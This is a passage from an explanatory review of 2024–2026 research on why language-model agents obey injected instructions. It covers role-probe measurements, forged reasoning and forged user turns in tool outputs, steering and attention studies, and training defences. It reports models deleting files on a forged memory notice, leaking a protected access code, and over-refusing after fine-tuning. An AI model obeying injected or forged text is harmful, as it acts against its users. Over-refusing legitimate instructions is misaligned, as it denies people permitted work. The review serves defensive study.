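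On gpt-oss-20b, the probe measured an average CoTness of 79 per cent for the forgeries, higher than the 68 per cent for the model's genuine reasoning, and 29 per cent for the reworded versions. Rewording only part of a forgery had a smaller effect on success. Turning the clipped syntax into normal sentences cut success from 61 to 26 per cent, replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning cut it to 42 per cent, and swapping the pronouns cut it only to 58 per cent. Across all 626 attempts, original and reworded, success rose from 9 per cent in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90 per cent in the group with the highest.

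In their June 2026 account of the work, Ye and colleagues remark that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount their own reasoning when it isn't in their usual style, but still can't identify whose text it is. If so, a model has to check its own notes before acting on them, which makes the notes a less reliable guide to what it will do. Ye and colleagues report no experiment to test this explanation. Outsiders can't run probes on closed models, and a model that had learned to read its role markers correctly would also resist forged reasoning.

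### One command under 212 labels

The case closest to the van purchase is a stranger's command that appears in a tool output and is labeled as the user's. Users have no single style to imitate or remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the label instead. They repeated the web-page test on gpt-oss-20b, placing the same command in 212 different templates. Some included a plain statement of who had written the command, others imitated the chat formats of other models or varied them slightly, and 30 had no indication of a role.

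The researchers ran 1,000 attempts, combining templates at random with ten Wikipedia articles, and measured Userness over the command's own tokens before the model wrote anything. The agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Templates that named the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness.

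Perhaps those templates were simply better attacks for some other reason. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from Userness and the declared role together:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if declared user) − 0.64 (if declared tool)

Userness runs from 0 to 1 here. It helps predict success even with the declared role held fixed, and each additional ten percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. At the same Userness, a template that declares the user role has 2.3 times the odds of success of one that declares the assistant role.

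An unsupported claim to speak for the user had a large effect here, unlike the false claims of authority in the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since gpt-oss-20b was also the easiest to fool in the original web-page test.

### Does the measured role cause the obedience?

The evidence so far shows that models obey a text more often when its measured userness is higher. Userness might cause the obedience, or it might be a by-product of whatever does.

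One of the paper's authors defended the causal interpretation in a reply to Mogford, a professional tester of AI security who had repeated the study and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The defense borrows a method from economics. When economists can't manipulate a suspected cause, they look for an instrument, something that shifts the cause and can affect the outcome only through it. The templates are the instrument here because they change how user-like the command appears to the model while the command stays the same. This is measured before the model replies, so the model's compliance can't have caused it. Any hidden factor behind both would have to vary with the real markers, respond to forged labels and make the model comply. The author thinks any realistic factor of that sort is either the role itself or a component of it.

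The phrase "a component of it" allows another explanation. User markers indicate who wrote a text, and also that the text is something to act on. A template might strengthen the second signal without the first, in which case the delegate would treat the seller's line as something to act on while still attributing it to the seller. A probe trained on real user markers could respond to either signal. A template may also help just by making the command stand out from the surrounding text.

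Mogford's replication on gpt-oss-20b reproduced the direction of the paper's main results, but not their size. To test causation, Mogford took 16 harmful requests with forged reasoning, in original and reworded form, and steered the model by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to its activations, without changing the text. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction readily changed the CoTness reading but barely changed the attack success rate.

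That looked like proof of a by-product until Mogford ran a control. The control steered the model along the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks it had refused, which should have changed its behaviour if any direction could. Steering reworded forgeries towards compliance should have raised their success rate but lowered it from 25 to 19 per cent, and steering the originals towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75 to 62 per cent. Steering in this set-up was too weak to show anything, so Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

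Replacing a forgery's activations with those of its reworded twin cut the success rate from 75 to 25 per cent, but random changes of the same size lowered it as much, so patching was too blunt a test. Mogford still leans towards the by-product explanation for two reasons. About 95 per cent of the difference in activations between the original and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe stops predicting success once style is held fixed.

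The author replied that rewording changes many things at once and that CoTness varies too little within one style to predict much. The author also agreed that the probe's directions are downstream measurements, and said that the team's early steering results had not been robust. The template experiment is the cleaner of the two, and in it Userness predicted success even among templates that all named the user.

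A larger set of interventions had different results on different models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a Microsoft defence that shifts a model's activations at every token of a tool output. On gpt-oss-20b, just shifting them along the axis between the user and tool roles changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, one of the four models in the original probe test, a matching shift had no effect. The defence worked on that model when it used a direction fitted to the difference between embedded instructions that the model had followed and ones it had resisted.

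The Userness readings differed between models in the same way. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined, but on Qwen3-30B Userness did not predict success. The original paper's two tests linking probe readings to success used only gpt-oss-20b, so they could not have shown this difference. Even on that model, the injected text had a more tool-like probe reading than the genuine record beside it in 96 per cent of samples. So in Russinovich's material, a successful injection needn't look like the user overall, only more like the user than a failed one does.

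Russinovich and Mogford both steered gpt-oss-20b and got different results, but these don't directly conflict because the experiments differed. Mogford used the reasoning direction against forged reasoning in a user's message, while Russinovich used the user–tool axis against instructions in tool outputs. Russinovich also found that one direction, which seemed to represent prohibition, separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the success rate at about 30 per cent, so a direction that detects attacks well may not help to stop them.

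Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, define role slightly differently, as whether a command is the user's request or material to work on. The same arithmetic problem was a request in one prompt and the text of a note to summarise in another, and in either role it could appear with or without quotation marks. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from its training data. A classifier given only length, position and punctuation performed close to chance.

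They then tested whether the role direction steers action. They took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and copied over only the part of the activations that lies along the role direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *d* (*d* · (*h*ᴰ − *h*))

Here *h* is the activation vector in the calculation prompt, *h*ᴰ is the one in the weather prompt, and *d* is the role direction, scaled to length 1. At layers 8 to 16 the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, although the role was already readable at those layers. At layers 18 to 22 it changed 82 to 98 per cent of choices, while copying everything except the swapped part changed 4 to 7 per cent.

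The result is odd because both prompts are requests from the user, and a direction that encoded only role shouldn't distinguish weather from arithmetic. By those layers, the direction must also encode something about the coming action, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap doesn't isolate role. An edit along the same direction is more relevant. On a controlled set of attacks, it lowered the success rate from 46 to 26 per cent without harming ordinary tasks, but on a smaller Qwen model the change was within sampling error.

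On this evidence, perceived role probably influences obedience in gpt-oss-20b and may do so in Qwen-2.5-7B, but in Qwen3-30B it looks like a by-product. The original claim that role confusion is the mechanism of prompt injection in general was broader, and it was based on four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They note that reasoning is less often linearly separable in other models than in gpt-oss-20b, so the most striking readings come from the model best suited to the method.

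### Role probes on newer models

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal states, including an adapted role probe. The study used Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless documents in the same layout. Gupta and Tembey trained their probe, like the original, on identical web text in different roles. But they measured Systemness, averaged over up to 16 tokens of the outside text, and placed that text in a user message. Their figures therefore measure how much outside text looks like a system message, so the study doesn't retest the original finding about Userness in tool outputs.

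| AUROC of the Systemness score | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks against harmless documents | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Successful attacks against harmless documents | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Failed attacks against harmless documents | 0.631 | 0.757 |

The 0.822 means that a successful attack scored higher than a harmless document about 82 per cent of the time, not that a detector would catch 82 per cent of attacks. The table doesn't directly compare successful attacks with failed ones, but on both models the successful ones looked more like system text, clearly on Qwen and slightly on Gemma. Some of this difference may come from how Gupta and Tembey assembled the attacks. To get enough successes, they replaced some failed attacks with variants that had an extra line claiming authority, and these variants make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. A line like that might raise Systemness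 by itself, and they acknowledge that length and wording may also matter.

A separate probe, trained to detect injections, scored higher on failed attacks (0.898 on Qwen) than on successful ones (0.637), perhaps because a blatant attack is easy both to detect and to refuse. A method that measures how far the model's attention has moved from the task to the outside text did best on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. Detecting an attack and complying with it can be separate within one model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also found this, with a probe that detected attacks well before the layers at which interventions changed the decision to comply.

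Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) come closest to a retest in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They point out that identifying a message's role is easy in principle. A model need only find the latest special token and read the role name after it, which a two-layer network can do. But ordinary training text doesn't force a model to learn this, because tone and anything that resembles a marker are equally good guides to the role there.

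To see which cues models rely on, the researchers asked them directly whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one set of conversations, several genuine messages were merged into one, so the tone was misleading but there were no false markers. In another, the messages were random web text with typed imitations of markers, so only the structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by tone but failed on imitated markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by tone. These results correct the original account, in which tone is the dominant cue, at least for 2026 models.

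Misleading tone and imitated markers together were much more effective. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 per cent of the attackers' requests when the real user made them and 29.7 per cent when they came from a forged user turn in a tool output, so it gave the forgery about as much authority as the user. Claude Opus 4.8 discounted the forgeries most, carrying out 22.0 per cent of the requests when they were forged and 34.8 per cent when the user made them. The attackers could insert any characters, including ones that some real tools would filter out. Even so, the result qualifies the June remark, because a model may have learned to resist forged reasoning and still accept a forged user turn.

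Edelman and colleagues also tested whether a model's own answers about who sent a text could be used to detect injections. The two open-weight models they tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, named the wrong sender for part of a tool output only when that part was an injection that had fooled them. This is good evidence for role confusion that doesn't depend on a linear probe. But the answers were useless for detection, because an attacker could tell the model what to say if asked who sent the text. When the injections included such an instruction, Gemma misattributed almost none of them and Qwen 25 per cent, so most went undetected.

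Probes still detected these attacks. The software that runs a model has a record of each message's true role, so it can raise an alarm whenever a probe classifies part of a tool output as something else. Ye and colleagues had left this use of their probes as an open question. Edelman and colleagues built probes the original way, chose the best of more than 100 configurations, and compared it with probes trained on whole conversations made of random tokens. The probes trained on random tokens detected more attacks at every low false-alarm rate. They also beat classifiers trained on realistic injections, though their own training data contained no injections or even coherent sentences. This training may have worked better because random tokens have no tone and because whole conversations, unlike a single marked passage, include boundaries between messages, but the experiments don't establish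 this.

The comparison counted only injections that had made the model act at least once in eight runs, and all of these injections impersonated somebody. The probes can't detect an attack without impersonation, such as when the van seller, writing openly as himself, tells a story about a telephone call with the buyer.

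## Does the model misjudge the source, or recognise it and obey anyway?

If the van buyer's delegate obeys the seller's line, it may have mistaken the line for the buyer's (misattribution), or it may have known the line was the seller's and let it override the buyer's limit (misranking). A researcher who looks at more than the payment should see different results for the two errors.

| What a researcher can check | If the delegate misattributes the line | If the delegate misranks it |
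|---|---|---|
| Its written reasoning | Treats the new limit as the buyer's decision | Notes that the line came from the seller, then follows it |
| Its internal reading of the line's role | Closer to a user message | Tool output, like the rest of the email |
| Its answer when asked who wrote the line | The buyer | The seller |
| The effect of forcing the internal reading to "tool output" | The payment stops | Nothing changes, because the reading was already correct |

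Researchers have tested the second row with role probes, and the results differ between models. Others have tried to find the fault by reading models' reasoning, asking models what they noticed, or changing their activations.

### The first step that fails

Kariyappa and Suh divide the job into three steps. A model must identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict between them, and carry out its decision in the reply. They had a language model read the reasoning behind each failed reply and assign the failure to the first step that went wrong. In the van case, the delegate might overlook the buyer's limit, notice it but decide that the seller's line overrides it, or conclude that the 9,000 limit still stands but pay 9,800 anyway.

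The researchers took their test cases from an existing benchmark in which a user's message contradicts the system message. Some cases involved formatting rules, such as the number of bullet points, and others involved a secret that the system message protected. To test the effect of distance, they put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two messages.

On the formatting rules, when the messages were adjacent, most of Qwen3.6-35B's failures occurred in resolving the conflict. As the gap between the messages grew, most occurred because it didn't mention the system's rule. Gemma 4 31B shifted the same way, though it failed less often. On the protected secrets, most of Qwen's failures were still in resolving the conflict, while most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were at the last step. In one such case, the system message defined an access code that must never appear in a reply, and the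 user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

Some failures fit neither diagnosis. A delegate that has lost track of the buyer's limit hasn't mistaken the seller for her or ranked him above her. The middle step also mixes the two diagnoses, because Kariyappa and Suh count getting an instruction's source wrong and applying the wrong ranking as the same kind of failure. Models probably rarely got the source wrong in their cases, since both messages were correctly labelled and nobody impersonated anyone.

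A model's reasoning is also incomplete evidence of what it has noticed. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of incompatible personas with equal authority. The models often recognised the incompatibility when asked directly, but rarely mentioned it while doing the task.

Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap. They told Gemma to answer only in English, and at the end of the conversation the user asked for the previous reply in French. When one exchange separated the rule from the request, Gemma kept to English in 61.7 per cent of cases, and when eight did, it never kept to English. Yet when asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right. This shows that the model can recognise the conflict, but the question prompts it to look back for the rule, so it may not have noticed the conflict while it was writing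 in French.

They used this ability to fix the failures in two ways. In one, a second copy of the model checks the conversation for conflicts while the first works on the reply. If it finds one, the first copy starts again with a warning. In the other, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if necessary. Reviewing drafts cut failures on the formatting rules by 81 to 99 per cent across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On AgentDojo, where the conflicting text arrives in tool outputs, both methods lowered the attack success rate on Gemma from 3.69 per cent to zero. But reviewing drafts took longer, and on Claude it raised a false alarm in 20.8 per cent of the harmless cases about protected information.

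An attacker who kept revising the message got through more often, and checking the input then cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by only 45 per cent. Across the models tested, the check had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model obeyed the attacker despite a warning about the conflict. This is the clearest sign in the study of a model recognising a conflict and obeying the wrong party, although it was another copy of the model that recognised the conflict.

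### Noticing a forgery and acting on it

For a while, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) seemed to provide a much more dramatic example. Leong gave an assistant a tool that deletes files and planted a record in its memory. The record falsely claimed institutional authority and called for a deletion. In some trials, a further instruction told the model to analyse the record before acting. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the fabricated authority in 98.7 per cent of these trials and deleted the files in 99.3 per cent.

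Leong withdrew that reading in October. The detection score came from a search for ten phrases, two of which appeared in the instruction to the model, so it counted replies such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". When Leong repeated the experiment with full records, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials, and the two language models used as judges never agreed that a reply had called the claim false. GPT-4.1-mini had examined the record, found it plausible and gone ahead, so on that evidence it was deceived.

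Two days before that repeat, Leong ran the same ten models on new versions of the record, with two wordings of the instruction to analyse it. Of 3,000 trials, 509 ended in deletion, and both judges found that the reply also expressed doubt in only 25 of those. The 25 included 12 distinct replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the 25 and stated that the record was forged, while GPT-4.1-nano produced the other seven and stated only that it couldn't verify the record. So a model can recognise a forgery and still act on it, but this was uncommon in these trials.

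Models were much more careful when told to check the record. In the exact repeat of the original experiment, GPT-5.5 deleted the files in all 150 trials without this instruction and in none with it. This fits a model that can question a record but doesn't do so unprompted. Part of the effect is suggestion, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 voiced suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials when told to check it. The wording also mattered. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials under one version of the instruction and in all 150 under a longer one that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

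A control experiment weakens both diagnoses. Leong replaced the forged notice with a casual request from a colleague who claimed no authority and explained that the files were old. All ten models deleted the files, in 71 to 150 of 150 trials each, and six did so more often than for the forged notice. The system message allowed deletion, so obeying wasn't necessarily a ranking error. The models may have been ready to act on any reasonable request in their memory. A delegate with the same habit might pay 9,800 because the seller's line sounded sensible, without working out who wrote it.

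It may also be impossible to recognise a forgery from the text alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the origin stated in a text, the origin indicated by its role, and an origin verified by something outside the text. If two parties could both have produced exactly the same input, a model cannot tell from that input which of them did. Leong's models could learn from a label that the notice came from memory, but not whether the institution named in the notice had written it.

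Leong had also hoped to show that models register sources internally. Probes on four open-weight models distinguished text labelled as system, user, memory or retrieved document with at least 97.5 per cent accuracy. But in a stricter test, the probes also perfectly separated two ways of attributing an instruction to the same person, "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", so they could have been detecting differences in phrasing. In 1,895 trials, steering along the source directions never changed whether a model mentioned the deletion tool. On most of the models, though, Leong couldn't confirm that steering could change behaviour at all, so this result doesn't show that source is irrelevant to the decision.

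### A model that usually sides with the user

Llama-3.1-8B is useful for studying ranking errors because it makes many of them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested it on 41 pairs of incompatible style rules, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, with one rule from the system and the other from the user. Llama followed the system message in about 10 per cent of conflicts. It was 29 points less likely to follow a rule when that rule was in the system message than when both rules were in the user's message.

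A probe on the last token before the reply predicted which rule would win with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based only on the pair of rules and their phrasing were 80 per cent accurate. The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Steering with an average of directions fitted to each conflict separately raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6 per cent.

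The paper concludes that a model can prefer the user and still contain a readable signal about the conflict. However, that signal predicts which rule the reply will follow. The researchers acknowledge that any model that sometimes follows one rule and sometimes the other must differ internally between the cases just before it answers. The signal doesn't show whether Llama had identified the system message as coming from a higher authority. The steering shows that the preference can be changed inside the model, as we would expect if the problem were misranking, but correcting a misread source might change it too.

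Gemma 3 27B, another model in the study, commented on the contradiction in 34.3 per cent of its replies, yet putting a rule in the system message gave it almost no advantage. Gemma 3's chat template has no system role and pastes the system message into the user's turn, so the model could detect that two rules clashed but had no label to rank them by.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) also studied Llama, extending the material by Geng and colleagues to 120,000 prompts. Zeng measured how strongly each rule pushed the model, through its attention, towards or away from the first word of its reply, and counted the conflict as detected when the two rules pushed in opposite directions.

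| Conflict | Rules push in opposite directions | Higher-ranked rule wins when they do |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority opinion against minority | 16.4% | 71.7% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of all prompts, but 71.7 per cent must be a share of only the prompts with opposing pushes, since these made up just 16.4 per cent of the total. Zeng infers that Llama detects conflicts between system and user more often, but rarely resolves them in the system's favour. "Detects" is too strong, because opposing pushes show only that two rules compete for the first word, which would also happen in a model that couldn't distinguish who wrote either.

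Zeng also steered Llama with the difference between its average states in the two kinds of conflict. Stronger steering made the answers shorter both when the system asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than thirty, and when the roles were reversed. Zeng takes this as a general boost to following instructions, whoever gives them. But a direction that only shortens answers would produce the same result, and in one of the two arrangements a random direction shortened them too.

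*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* points more towards a separate decision to obey. It tested five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters as customer service agents whose users tried to talk them out of the role. In Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers examined most closely, a probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Replacing the model's state with its average state from attacks it had resisted did almost nothing in early layers, but in late layers it reversed 77 to 92 per cent of failures in the main tests.

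A further check used prompts that the same model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed. Inserting the average state from resisted attempts raised resistance from 57 to 93 per cent, while inserting the average state from successful attacks left it at 54 per cent. Because the prompts stayed the same, their wording can't explain the change.

An attack differs from an ordinary question in its wording, and a probe can detect that difference without the model knowing who is speaking. The result therefore doesn't show that the model recognises the intruder early and gives in late. It also didn't carry over to the van seller's situation. When the researchers put the attack in a retrieved document, the same kind of intervention reversed 43.3 per cent of failures, but a random change of equal size reversed just as many.

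### Attention moves to the embedded instruction

Attention offers another view of the moment when a counterparty's text takes over. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which work in parallel and compute their own weights over the input. *Attention Tracker* (2024) reported that prompt injection causes a "distraction effect", which *Heads of Security* (2026) describes as certain heads shifting their attention from the user's instruction to the embedded one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) writes the measure for one head as

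focus score = *A*(*I*) / (*A*(*I*) + *A*(*D*))

where *A*(*I*) is the total attention on the instruction and *A*(*D*) the total on the data. A score of 0.8, for example, means that four-fifths of this attention is on the user's request, and a sharp fall suggests an attack. The method chooses which heads to watch by comparing harmless and malicious examples, and it assumes that an attack always draws attention away from the user. It worked well on successful attacks in the comparison by Gupta and Tembey described earlier.

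The shift in attention might be a cause of obedience or a consequence of it. *IterInject* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with 90 AgentDojo cases, 28 of them successful attacks. Blocking attention to the embedded text in the middle layers (31 to 47) reversed 32 per cent of the successes, or about nine cases, compared with 14 per cent in early layers and 11 per cent in late layers. Boosting attention to the embedded text in the middle layers turned between 16 and 47 per cent of failed attacks into successes, depending on the strength of the boost. So attention contributes to obedience, although with 28 successes the differences between layers amount to five or six cases.

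The amount of attention a piece of text draws doesn't alone determine how much it affects the model's output. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied automatic grading of student answers that contained injected requests for marks. The injected text drew more attention than the marking rubric, and adding a defensive instruction shifted some attention back. But across the three defensive instructions tested, drawing more attention didn't necessarily make an instruction more effective. The researchers think position and framing explain the difference.

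We can't use attention to distinguish the two diagnoses either. A model acting for a buyer attends to the seller's message whether it mistakes the seller for the buyer or recognises the seller and obeys anyway. A shift in attention shows that a text is influencing the reply, but not whose text the model takes it to be.

### Different conflicts and the experiment that would decide

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different conflicts. When a system message openly contradicts a user, both texts are correctly labelled, and a model can fail by forgetting one rule or by ranking them badly. Misattribution is more likely to matter when somebody impersonates the principal, and the evidence for it is better in those cases. In the tests by Edelman and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B named the wrong sender only for injected text that had fooled them, whereas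 a model that recognised the sender but gave its text the wrong priority would have named the right one.

The same model can also do well on one kind of conflict and badly on another. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gpt-oss-20b followed the system message's rule 20 points more often than the same-channel control predicted. Yet it also uploaded the secrets file more often than any other model when a web page contained a forged user command. These tests compare different pairs of roles, but they suggest that a model can learn to rank roles and still misjudge whose text it is reading. A van seller who imitates the buyer and one who openly demands 9,800 might therefore exploit separate weaknesses.

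Yu and colleagues have come closest to settling this question by experiment. They took AgentDojo runs on Slack tasks in which Qwen-2.5-7B had followed an injection and matching runs in which it had resisted, and swapped the model's internal states between them at one late layer. States from the successful attacks raised the attack success rate in the resisted runs to 65.4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered the rate in the successful runs to 15.2 per cent. But a complete state contains everything the model has computed up to that layer, including what it is about to do, so these results don't show whether the model misjudged the source. Yu and colleagues also swapped states along the role direction only, but they used pairs of genuine user requests, so that test never replaced one source with another.

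The missing experiment would give the delegate the same command twice, once as the buyer's real request and once as a line in the seller's email. Researchers would isolate the difference between the delegate's internal states in the two cases, then use it to make the line register as the seller's in runs where the delegate had obeyed the email. If the delegate had mistaken the line for the buyer's request, this edit should stop the payment. If it had recognised the line as the seller's and obeyed anyway, the edit should change nothing.

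A null result would need a check that the edit worked, which the steering experiments by Mogford and Leong lacked. The edit should change the delegate's answer when it is asked who wrote the line, and should make the delegate hesitate when applied to a genuine request from the buyer. The researchers should also include an order that the seller signs in his own name. Editing perceived authorship shouldn't change the delegate's response to that order, because the signature already identifies the seller.

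The design would also have to separate who wrote a text from whether the text calls for action, which the role direction in the work by Yu and colleagues combines. The delegate should act on the seller's question about viewing times, even though he wrote it, but shouldn't carry out a note that the buyer pastes in only for a summary, even though it comes from her. A signal that groups the seller's question with his description of the clutch, and the buyer's note with her requests, would track who wrote the text. Researchers could then test whether changing that signal alone changes the payment.

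## Training experiments: what models learn to use as a sign of source

A language model is trained on so much text that nobody can tell which part taught it to mistake a seller's message for the buyer's. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on data they control and then testing what it has learned to use to identify the source of a message. If the model relies on something other than the role markers, they can change the data or the design and see whether the mistake goes away.

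### Resisting attacks without telling roles apart

Developers often fine-tune models on examples of attacks, and the tuned models resist similar attacks well. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that such a model may have learned to identify who is speaking, or only to recognize what an attack looks like. The usual tests can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the hostile text is always in the user's message in both training and testing.

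The researchers tested 50 cases. In each, the system message set up an assistant that had to refuse certain requests, such as a financial assistant that must not recommend specific investments, and the user made such a request. The researchers then added the same sentence, which told the model to drop its constraints, either to the user's message, where it has no authority over the system's rules, or to the end of the system message, where it has the operator's authority.

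The original GPT-3.5 refused every time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent of the time when it was in the system message, so role made some difference. After fine-tuning on examples that taught it to rank system messages above user messages, it refused 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.2 per cent in the second. Refusing isn't clearly wrong when a system message sets a rule and then cancels it, but a model that relied on role should still have treated the two cases differently. The tuned model seems to have learned to refuse whenever it saw that kind of sentence. A delegate with the same habit might ignore the van buyer when she actually raises her limit, because her message resembles the seller's trick.

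### Harmless training and hostile tests

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each, the system message gave a task, and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a separate request. For example, the task might be to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text might ask what would happen if humans could live forever. The right reply is "Hypothetical", and a model that speculates about immortality has taken the user's text as an instruction.

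The tests used real attacks, mostly from online games in which players try to steal a password or talk their way past a guard. This training included no attacks, so the model couldn't pass the tests by remembering them from it. The table shows the share of attacks that the model resisted. The last two columns show two attempts to improve the training, made after the researchers saw how the model failed.

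| Attack collection | Before fine-tuning | Harmless examples | Harmless examples, with swapped copies added | Harmless examples, with positions shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the instructions | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust, taking over the task | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

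The harmless examples helped a lot, but the failures showed that the model had learned something other than roles. In one test, the system message told the model to check for a password and then grant or deny access. The user instead asked it to check the grammar of a sentence that granted access. The model did so and printed the sentence, which let the attacker in. Its training had included similar language tasks, always in the system message, so it may have learned to carry out such tasks wherever they appeared.

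Wang and colleagues tested whether a model relied on role by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in examples held out of training. If it did, its answers should have changed, because the text that had been material was now the task. The answers stayed largely the same. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with answers that ignored the user message. The model could no longer infer the role from the type of task, and resistance to extraction rose from 33 to 96 per cent.

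### The opening words count most

The improved model had another weakness. Many real system messages begin with general remarks about being a helpful assistant before the task itself. When Wang and colleagues added such remarks before the task, the model resisted far fewer attacks. Adding the same remarks after the task did much less harm. On a simplified attack they designed to study the effect, the first few added sentences cut accuracy from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent.

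The meaning of the remarks could have distracted the model, so the researchers also changed only the distance between the start of the text and the task. In one version, they inserted blank tokens before the task. In another, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers, so that the task appeared to be further from the start. In both versions, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction. They concluded that it gave special weight to the first words it read and ranked everything after them equally, including the real task and the attacker's message.

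In the live chat described at the start, a developer puts the buyer's wishes in the system message. If that message opened with a paragraph about the shopping service, a model with this habit would give her limit of 9,000 no more weight than the seller's lines. Other models use position differently. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen models usually followed the later message. Both kinds of model rely on a text's position instead of its role.

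Wang and colleagues suspect that models take these shortcuts because role markers are a weak signal. Pretraining includes little marked text, but it seems to make models very good at recognising the beginning of a text.

### A gap in the position numbers

Their remedy was to mark the difference between roles at every token by shifting the position numbers. If the last token of the system message has position *k*, the first token of the user's message normally has position *k* + 1. They changed it to *k* + 1 + *d*, where *d* is a fixed gap, and kept the token order within each message. With a gap of 512, a user message that would have started at position 9 starts at 521. They then fine-tuned the model on the same harmless examples.

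On Llama, the gap raised resistance to extraction from 33 to 62 per cent but barely changed resistance to takeover, and it slightly lowered one of the Gandalf scores (see the last column of the table). On Gemma-2-9B, resistance to extraction rose from 70 to 92 per cent and resistance to takeover from 37 to 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary password checks changed by at most two points. Training the marker tokens' vectors had almost no effect on Llama.

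The swapped examples helped more than the gap in three of the four tests on Llama. Wang and colleagues object that removing one shortcut at a time never ends, and their results support this, since the model trained on swapped examples relied on opening words. A clearer signal may not solve the problem either, because a model still has to learn to use it. These models also had an easier task than a delegate does, because they always had to treat the user's text as material.

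### A learned offset for each role

Role can also be built into the token vectors. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the input into system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns one extra vector for each kind during fine-tuning, and the software adds it to the starting vector of every token of that kind. The word "settle" then starts from a different vector in the buyer's message than in the seller's email. Nothing the seller types changes which vector is added, and that vector is as strong at the end of a long email as at the beginning.

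They tested the offsets on Llama-2-13B, and the design also shows how much training on attacks contributes. They trained some models only on harmless examples and others also on examples with embedded instructions that the model had to ignore. The test attacks tried to make the model print a particular word. They appeared either at the end of the data, much as in the attack training, or at both the beginning and the end. The table shows the share of attacks the models resisted.

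| Training | Place of the attack | Special markers only | Markers and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | End | 50.6% | 66.4% |
| Harmless | Beginning and end | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With attacks | End | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With attacks | Beginning and end | 82.9% | 90.3% |

Attack training helped much more than the offsets, especially against attacks placed where they had appeared in training. The offsets gave some extra protection when training had not prepared the model for the attack, but they depended on the special markers. When the researchers marked the parts of the input with ordinary text instead, models trained on harmless examples resisted about 25 per cent of a wider set of attacks with or without offsets.

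A further test raises doubts about how the offsets work. Wu and colleagues mislabelled outside data by giving it the offset meant for user text. A Llama-3-8B model trained on harmless examples resisted 82.2 per cent of simple attacks with the correct offset and 76.4 per cent with the wrong one, while a model without offsets resisted 64.4 per cent. So only about a third of the improvement depended on labelling the data correctly. The model trained on attacks relied on the label more. Its resistance fell from 87.0 to 76.9 per cent with the wrong offset, below the 83.7 per cent it reached without offsets.

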